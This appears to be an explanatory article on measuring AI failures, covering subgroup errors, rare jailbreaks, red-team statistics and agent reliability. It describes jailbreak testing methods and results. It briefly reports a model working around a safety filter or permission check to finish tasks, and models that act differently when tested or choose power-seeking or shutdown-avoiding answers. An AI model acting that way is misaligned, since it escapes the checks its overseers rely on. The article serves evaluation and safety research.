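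Small size is only one cause of poor performance in a subgroup. A hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 90.0% of 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of 81 fractures of one uncommon type. On a set of limb X-rays, however, a model did worse on a more common condition. Its AUC was 0.98 for metal hardware, present in 11% of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, present in 43%. The original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the model learned from many wrong examples, and the visual signs of the disease are also subtle. More data with the same labels would probably not have solved this.

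These tests are several years old, but the problem still appears in current research. *Beyond Metadata*, a July 2026 paper on medical imaging, notes that the important failures do not always match the information developers have about their patients. It lists hospital-specific artifacts and features of the care process, such as the chest drain, among the misleading cues.

### Face recognition by skin type and sex

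The best-known study of subgroup errors examined programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another. They then assembled a more balanced set of faces and used it to test three commercial programs. The highest error rate was 34.7% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin.

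Later tests moved from guessing gender to matching faces, which is what police and border agencies use the technology for. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported error rates for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, Buolamwini called the results a "comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that developers had overcome the problem.

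A test published in December 2025 shows how large the differences could still be in a system in daily use. British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the software behind those searches, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 images.

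In 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database, the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times (99.9%). The three exceptions were spread across different groups, so by this measure the software worked almost equally well for everyone. But a search always has a best match, even if the person isn't in the database, so police can set a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the software returns nobody. A search is a false positive if it returns someone even though the person searched for isn't in the database.

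| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 8.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more true matches in every hundred searches, but almost all of the added false positives come from searches for Black and Asian people. At 0.80 the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. For Black women it was 9.9%. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so that figure is uncertain by about five points either way, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. At 0.90 the software produced no false positives, but the share of true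 matches it found differed by group, at 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives the true-match rate at the setting police use as "over 99%". In the table, only thresholds at or below about 0.80 reach that rate, and the false positives are concentrated at those thresholds. Police forces had reasons to prefer a low threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

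An overall false-positive rate from police searches would also understate the problem because of the mix of people searched. At a threshold of 0.70, the laboratory calculated that 34% of searches would produce a false positive if every combination of ethnicity and sex were equally common, but 13% would if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests, so even their false-positive rate of 71.6% adds less than one percentage point to the overall rate.

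The people at risk from a false positive are those already in the database, who may appear on a list of candidates for a crime they had nothing to do with. Most of them belong to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a match, but the laboratory did not measure how many errors they catch. Real searches are probably harder than the test, because the volunteers' photographs were generally good and police often use security camera images. The real database is also about a hundred times as large, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

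The Home Office had by then bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers' photographs, reports a range of thresholds at which the new algorithm found every true match and produced no false positives, so no gap between groups was possible. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until 5% of searches gave a false positive, it found significant differences by age but not by ethnicity or sex. At a very strict threshold, where the algorithm found 95% of true matches overall, it found 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. Even with these differences, the new algorithm was much better for the groups that the old one had served worst.

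### Accuracy on the line

The Idemia result supports a general argument against worrying too much about averages. If models that are better on average are usually better for every group, raising the average will also help people in small groups, and a developer may not need to treat those groups separately.

The main evidence comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who trained more than 3,000 models. They measured each model's accuracy on familiar data, meaning new examples from the same source as its training data, and on data from a different source. They then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of sources the points fell close to a rising straight line,

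Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

where Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than a gain from 50% to 51%. Models usually did worse on the new data, but a model that beat another on familiar data almost always beat it on the new data too.

For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a straight-line fit from accuracy on familiar data explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version. The pattern held for old and new kinds of model, small and large training sets, and short and long training. In a satellite-image task, Miller and colleagues measured accuracy on new data in the worst-performing region of the world. The line still explained 98.4% of the variation across 162 models, so models with better average accuracy on familiar data also tended to do better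 for the worst-off group.

The line also gives evidence about misleading cues, such as the background in Waterbirds. If models often gained accuracy on familiar data by learning cues that fail elsewhere, the models most accurate on familiar data should do relatively badly on new data. A rising line suggests that this is rare, or that the harm is small compared with a better model's other improvements.

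Miller and colleagues found exceptions, however. In one, models looked for tumors in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently. Accuracy on familiar samples barely predicted which of these models would work at the new hospital.

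### Subsets where the relation reverses

A rising line for all the new data could still hide a falling line for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a method called OODSelect. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, the usual term for data from a different source.)

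They began by training up to 4,200 models on one task and measuring each one's accuracy on familiar data. They then ran every model on every example from the new source and recorded whether it was right. Next, a program searched for a set of S examples on which the models with the highest familiar accuracy did worst relative to the others. It gave each example a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to minimize

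correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on selected examples) + λ × (S − Σ s)²

where the last term keeps the selection close to the chosen size and λ sets how strictly it does so. A correlation of 1 means that the two accuracies rise together in a perfect line, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. The researchers used 60% of the models to select the examples and 20% to choose between settings, and they reported correlations for the remaining 20%.

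In the chest X-ray task, models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth from a different institution. The correlation was 0.85 across all 71,433 new X-rays, but −0.46 for a selected subset of 55,000 and −0.99 for one of 30,000. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered about 75% of the chest X-rays, half of the online comments in a toxic language detection task, and 6% of the images in a task on recognizing objects in sketches. Models that did better on chest X-rays overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

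Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. The experiments support a weaker claim. The researchers found a reversed correlation on subsets of those sizes, but a correlation of −0.46 means that accuracy on familiar data explains only about a fifth of the variation in models' accuracy on a subset. The best model on familiar data could therefore rank almost anywhere on such a subset.

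Because of how the subsets are selected, their size also overstates the problem. Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 new images right and model B gets 850. Both are right on 780 images, both are wrong on 30, only A is right on 120, and only B is right on 70. If we leave out 51 of the images that only A got right, B leads by 850 to 849 on the remaining 949, so the model that is better overall does worse on a subset containing about 95% of the images.

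OODSelect has a harder task, because the reversal has to hold for hundreds of models that played no part in the selection. This is good evidence that models with higher accuracy on familiar data consistently get some images wrong. But once the program has found enough of these images, it can add others that better models classify as well as weaker models do, or better, as long as the overall correlation stays negative. The 75% figure is the size of the largest such mixture, so the share of patients for whom better models do worse could be much smaller. A correlation also doesn't measure how many extra errors better models make on those patients.

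Salaudeen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the reversal. The correlation stayed clearly positive in random subsets of more than a few hundred X-rays, so sampling alone does not cause it. Difficulty does not explain most of it either. Among the 7,500 X-rays that models most often got wrong, the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for an OODSelect subset of the same size. The reversal weakened but remained when they selected X-rays with one family of models and tested with another.

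Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not images, so they reported results on the same X-rays that the program had selected. They therefore don't know how large a subset of the next year's patients would show the reversal. The reversal was also absent from a group of vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and were not trained on these tasks. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution that this may not show robustness, because the models may have seen both sources during training, or neither. In the published abstract, they write that the rising line "can be" an artifact of aggregation, where an earlier version had "is often".

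### When a gap narrows

Even when accuracy improves for every group, the gap between groups can grow, because one group may gain faster than another. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 vision models on photographs of household objects from around the world. On DollarStreet, a set of 38,000 images from 54 countries, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on objects from both Europe and Africa. But accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest.

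Errors on African images became less common, so they were not a persistent failure by the definition in the first section. Newer models worked better for users in Africa, but the gap between them and users in Europe widened. On GeoDE, another set of household photographs, accuracy rose at similar rates in both regions, with no trend toward a wider gap. The gap therefore does not always widen as models improve, and the widening on DollarStreet may have depended on which objects and homes the photographs showed.

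Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in several languages, compared small and large models from the same families. Accuracy rose with size in most families. The spread in accuracy between languages narrowed for the largest models in two families (OpenAI's GPT-OSS and one branch of Alibaba's Qwen3) but widened in three others, including another branch of Qwen3. Low starting scores may explain part of the widening, because when a model fails most tasks in every language, its scores can't differ much between languages.

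Model size, as well as the amount of training data in each language, may help explain such gaps. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that held the amount of data constant and varied only the size of the model. Larger models had a wider gap between some varieties of English and others. A larger model may learn more from the same text, but speakers of the better-served varieties seem to have benefited more.

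*DialectLLM* (2026) shows how an average can also make a weak model look fairer than it is. When asked to identify the dialect of a conversation, small models tended to answer with a common one, such as standard American or British English, whatever the speakers were using. They still scored well on short conversations because a few lines of text are often valid in several dialects, and the common answer counted as correct. Longer conversations revealed this tendency. Larger models did better, but the gains eventually leveled off.

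Accuracy in two groups can also converge because the more accurate group has little room to improve. If accuracy is 98% in one group and 80% in another, the first can gain at most two points, so almost any substantial improvement in the second narrows the gap. The Idemia algorithm is the extreme case, since at its best settings it makes no errors in any group. Before errors reach zero, the gap can narrow in absolute terms while widening in relative terms. If errors fall from 4% to 1% in one group and from 10% to 5% in another, the difference shrinks from six points to four, but the ratio of the second group's error rate to the first's rises from 2.5 to 5.

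Improving a model overall is most likely to close a gap between two groups when their errors have the same cause, such as blurred images or a model too small for the task. It is least likely to help when the model relies on a cue that works only for the majority, when the labels for one group are poor, or when the operator sets a threshold that benefits one group by allowing more errors for the other. Those problems need more specific remedies. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision model on more geographically representative images, and the gap between regions fell by more than two thirds on both sets of photographs.

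## Jailbreaks and other rare failures

Breaking a score down by subgroup does not help when a failure is so rare that the test contains no example of it. Many jailbreaks are this rare. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Companies and outside testers look for jailbreaks before a model's release and often find few or none. How reassuring that is depends on how hard they looked and how many people will use the model.

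### What a clean test can show

Rare failures also occur without an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found rare cases in which the model had worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check to finish a user's task. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

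For a failure with a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability that a test of 1,000 cases contains none is

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.905

so about 90% of such tests would come back clean. In a million uses, the same failure should occur about 100 times. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it even once needs about 30,000 cases. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general: events that nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

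A test of this size also does little to help compare two versions. If the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that both versions will pass a 1,000-case test without a failure, and an 8% chance that the newer, worse version will fail fewer cases than the older one. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points, which almost any other improvement will offset.

A clean result does put a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, then n independent cases all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

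p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized this bound in 1983.

| Cases, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
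| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | less than 0.01% |

After 1,000 clean cases, the bound means that a model with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 cases. This doesn't show that the model's failure rate is probably near 0.3%, or that the rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

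The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the cases are independent. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Dependence between cases can raise the bound even more. Anthropic uses 16 scenarios, with 10 conversations each, to test whether its models will assist influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media. If all 160 conversations were independent, a perfect score would give a bound of 1.9%. If the ten conversations from each scenario always pass or fail together, the test has only 16 independent cases and the bound rises to 17%.

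Finally, the test cases have to resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Prompts that testers write to break a model are much more hostile than ordinary requests, so the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate among all users. Attackers may also find approaches after release that the testers never tried, and a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

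Some critics have gone further and questioned whether safety benchmarks are worth anything. Kaur argues that their value depends on how common the failure is. To measure it, Kaur takes two hypotheses, one with a harm rate of p and one with half that rate, and calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between them:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and p = 1%, Λ is 0.07, so a clean result makes the higher rate about 14 times less likely relative to the lower one. Even a single failure would favor the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would normally produce about five. At p = 0.1%, however, Λ is 0.77, and a clean result hardly changes the odds. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit for a benchmark. Even at that size, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

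These calculations show how strong the evidence from a clean result would be, but they don't account for how unlikely that result may be. By Kaur's formula, 458 prompts without a failure cut the odds of a 1% failure rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, by a factor of ten. But a model whose true rate is 0.5% has only about a 10% chance of getting through 458 prompts without a failure. A tester who wants to confirm that a harm rate has halved therefore needs a test large enough to compare failure counts, since both versions will probably produce failures.

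### Attempts and targets

Testers usually summarize attacks with an attack success rate, which can mean two things. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per target after k attempts is the share of targets, such as harmful requests, on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If there are N targets and each attempt on target i succeeds with probability p_i, independently of the others, then

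rate per attempt = (1/N) × Σ p_i

rate per target after k attempts = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Testers of ordinary tasks call the second quantity pass@k, as opposed to pass^k, the chance of success in all k runs.

Models with the same attack success rate per attempt can have very different success rates per target. In the table below, an attacker has a 1% chance of success on the first try against each of three invented models, which differ only in how that risk is spread across inputs.

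| Attempts on each input | Every input works 1% of the time | One input in ten works 10% of the time | One input in a hundred always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0% | 1% |

An attacker who tries any one harmful request 100 times against the first model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating a request does not help against the third model. If the attacker instead tries 100 different inputs chosen at random, once each, the chance of at least one success is 63% against all three models.

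The risks also differ after the first success. Anyone who finds the third model's weak input can use it every time and share it with others, but the developer can block that input once someone reports it. The first model has no particular input to block, so its developer would have to lower the failure rate across all inputs or limit retries.

Two teams may report attack success rates of 1% and 63% for identical models if one counts the share of attempts that succeed and the other counts the share of targets for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" of this general kind.

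Real attackers also learn from each refusal, which breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a language model plays the attacker. It can call the tested model up to 400 times and gets feedback whenever a safeguard blocks it. Its chance of success may grow over time, so the formula above can understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

A high attack success rate does not necessarily make an attack useful for testing. In Kaur's invented example, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team also broke 90% of safe models, its failure would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Skilled attackers can therefore provide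 as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts, but only if they succeed much less often against safe models than against unsafe ones, and testers seldom know both rates.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful ignores near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the fiftieth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the small chances of such successes to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer to that input shows a given behavior.

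They then define two risks for a model that receives n inputs. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n inputs, and so describes the most effective jailbreak. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one input produces the behavior when the model answers each input once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 100,000 inputs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of them elicits it, is 63%. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the aggregate risk could likewise be high even though no single input worked often.

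To forecast the worst-query risk, they first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p but spreads out the very small values. They rank the inputs by score and keep the ten highest. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the top score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth marks the top 1 in 100. They then fit a straight line through the ten points,

ln(share of inputs with a score of at least ψ) = a × ψ + b

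and extend it to the share they care about, such as 1 in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, offers some justification for the line. It predicts that the top end of most distributions takes one of three forms, and the line fits one of them.

In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, the top 1 in 100 inputs have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−4. A tenfold increase in the number of inputs has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor, to 2.67 for 10,000 inputs and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the best of 100,000 inputs is therefore 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. An attacker with that input would need around 60 tries on average, although no input in the test worked more than about once in 10,000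 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests per substance and calculated, for several Claude models from 2024, how likely each request was to produce one specific harmful answer. This let them make a forecast from a small sample and check it against the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases.

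Across all the sample sizes tested, including tests of only 100 requests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average absolute error was below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny, but the average relative error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average.

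Fitting a line through the top ten scores still did better than the simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all of them. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make developers overconfident. For aggregate risk, the line's forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the bell curve.

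Calculating the probability of one exact answer takes little compute, but a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a particular keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was only a factor of about 1.5. However, the keyword is a rough guide to whether an answer would help anyone, and the experiment needed much more compute because of the repeated answers.

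The method also works for failures that need no attacker. Companies often give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, to adapt it to a job such as sales or medical advice. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely answer. Those are the cases where a developer needs a forecast.

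The researchers acknowledge several limits. A line through ten points depends heavily on which inputs were in the test. In the example above, if the top input had a probability of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would drop from 1.7% to 0.6%. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the linear pattern holds. The experiments extended forecasts by at most a factor of about a thousand, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. The researchers also assume that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, although real attackers change their approach when something fails.

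Later research has focused on estimating these probabilities with less computing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where simple repetition would take far too much computing. For a probability of 1 in a billion, the 3/n rule would require about three billion clean answers. The paper also introduces a way to score the estimates that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

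### Growing resistance to jailbreaks

Some safeguards now take attackers much more effort to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests companies' safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

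AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a success rate per system would have stayed at 100% and shown no progress. The extra hours needed to jailbreak the second system matter because they deter people with less skill or time, but they did not make the jailbreak any less effective. Once AISI had a universal jailbreak, the answers it extracted were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may become a less useful measure.

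The 40-fold increase also comes from a single pair of systems and from biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found much less progress at some companies and in other categories of misuse, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Models that anyone can download are especially hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards. An average over all these systems and categories would hide both the large gain in biology and the lack of a similar gain elsewhere.

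A developer can't count on a more capable model being harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the work that companies put into them.

Results for Anthropic's models in 2026 show how rare successful attacks can become, and how hard it is to agree on a count. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific, fairly simple tasks. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to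 SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a large improvement, but the danger in the remaining cases depends on whether they are random or tied to specific wordings. If every attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who can retry freely will soon succeed, whereas an attacker facing a filter that always misses a few wordings has to find one of them to succeed.

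Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and replaced it with a newer version in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Gray Swan, an outside security firm, had tested Fable 5.1 by running an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 100 gives an upper bound of 3% on this attacker's success rate on similar harmful questions.

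Another firm, Trajectory Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get it to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The firm never obtained a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Four of them ended in a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy permitted the individual requests that Fable 5.1 answered, and the company expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. By that reasoning there were no jailbreaks, but counting every session that ended in a working attack gives four.

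The same model had less favorable results in Anthropic's own tests of harmful requests. The table compares it with Fable 5 on the API, which outside developers use, and on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. The API tests used no system prompt, while Claude.ai's system prompt includes safety instructions. The figures are the share of responses or conversations that Anthropic judged harmless or appropriate. The tests did not include the extra filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies in production.

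| Test | Fable 5, API | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5, Claude.ai | Fable 5.1, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all subjects | 96.9% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Self-harm, single request | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Self-harm, long conversation | 58% | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Child safety, single request | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, long conversation | 88% | 84% | 98% | 100% |

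On the API, the share of harmful requests that got an undesirable response rose from 3.1% to 5.3% between the two versions, even though the newer one did better on most of Anthropic's tests of ability. In these tests, the failure therefore persisted across the two versions. It was probably less serious than it looks, because Anthropic grades strictly. Many of the flagged responses discouraged illegal drug use but included too much practical detail. On Claude.ai, the rate of undesirable responses stayed just under 0.5%.

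The largest gap in the table is between single requests and long conversations. Fable 5.1 handled 99.3% of single requests about self-harm without causing harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of long conversations about it. Longer conversations give the model more chances to fail, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies would still go well 87% of the time. The long conversations are also harder, because a simulated user with an assigned persona and tactics keeps pressing the model. Anthropic also grades them by different criteria. Its reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation.

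Fable 5.1 scored two points higher than Fable 5 in these conversations, but the margin of error is 14 points, so the gain is not evidence of progress. The system prompt made a much larger difference, raising Fable 5.1's result from 60% to 94%. Anthropic encourages developers who use the API to add similar safeguards wherever their users may be in distress.

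## Inconsistent results and regressions between versions

People who give an AI system ordinary work usually need it to succeed every time. Testers often run each task only once, so they can't tell whether the system would succeed again. This matters most for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a booking database.

Suppose two agents both score 90%. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Two measures distinguish the agents. One is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, which has the same formula as the attack success rate per target in the previous section. The other is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. With N tasks, and a chance p_i of success on task i in each independent run,

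pass^k = (1/N) × Σ p_i^k

With a single run, both measures equal the ordinary accuracy.

| Runs of each task | Agent A, at least one success | Agent A, all successes | Agent B, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 43% | 90% |

If eight customers send the same request, agent A has only a 43% chance of serving all of them correctly. Agent B is easier to manage, because its operator can identify the requests it fails on and send them to staff. But a programmer with a good automatic check for each answer would prefer agent A, because running it again almost always produces a correct answer, while agent B fails the same tasks every time.

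Testers estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, which is slightly too high because it allows a run to be paired with itself.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that pass^5 was 11 to 23 points below the single-attempt score for most of the models it covers. Toloka sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary scores are inadequate. Its figures suggest that the typical agent is more like agent B than agent A. A model with a 70% chance of completing each task would have a pass^5 of only 17%, a drop of 53 points. A much smaller drop means the model nearly always completes or nearly always fails most tasks.

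### Repeated runs of 15 models

The most detailed study of this problem is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

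Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, but the results still varied. Rounding in the calculations can depend on how busy the server is, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. In a long task, one different choice early on can lead the agent to take different steps later.

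The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced faults such as failed tool calls, and changed the format of the data. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up under faults, changed formats and reworded instructions |
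| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe violations.

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a given task. The score is the average over all tasks of

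(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if all the runs have the same outcome and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Take four tasks on which an agent succeeds in five, four, three and none of its five runs. They score 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1, so its outcome consistency is 0.60. Its accuracy is also 60%, because 12 of the 20 runs succeeded.

The study's preprint used a faulty formula for consistency. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, so a task with four successes out of five scored the same as one with three. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore not comparable with the corrected ones.

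Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low. Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Most models handled technical faults well, but some were still sensitive to how the instructions were worded.

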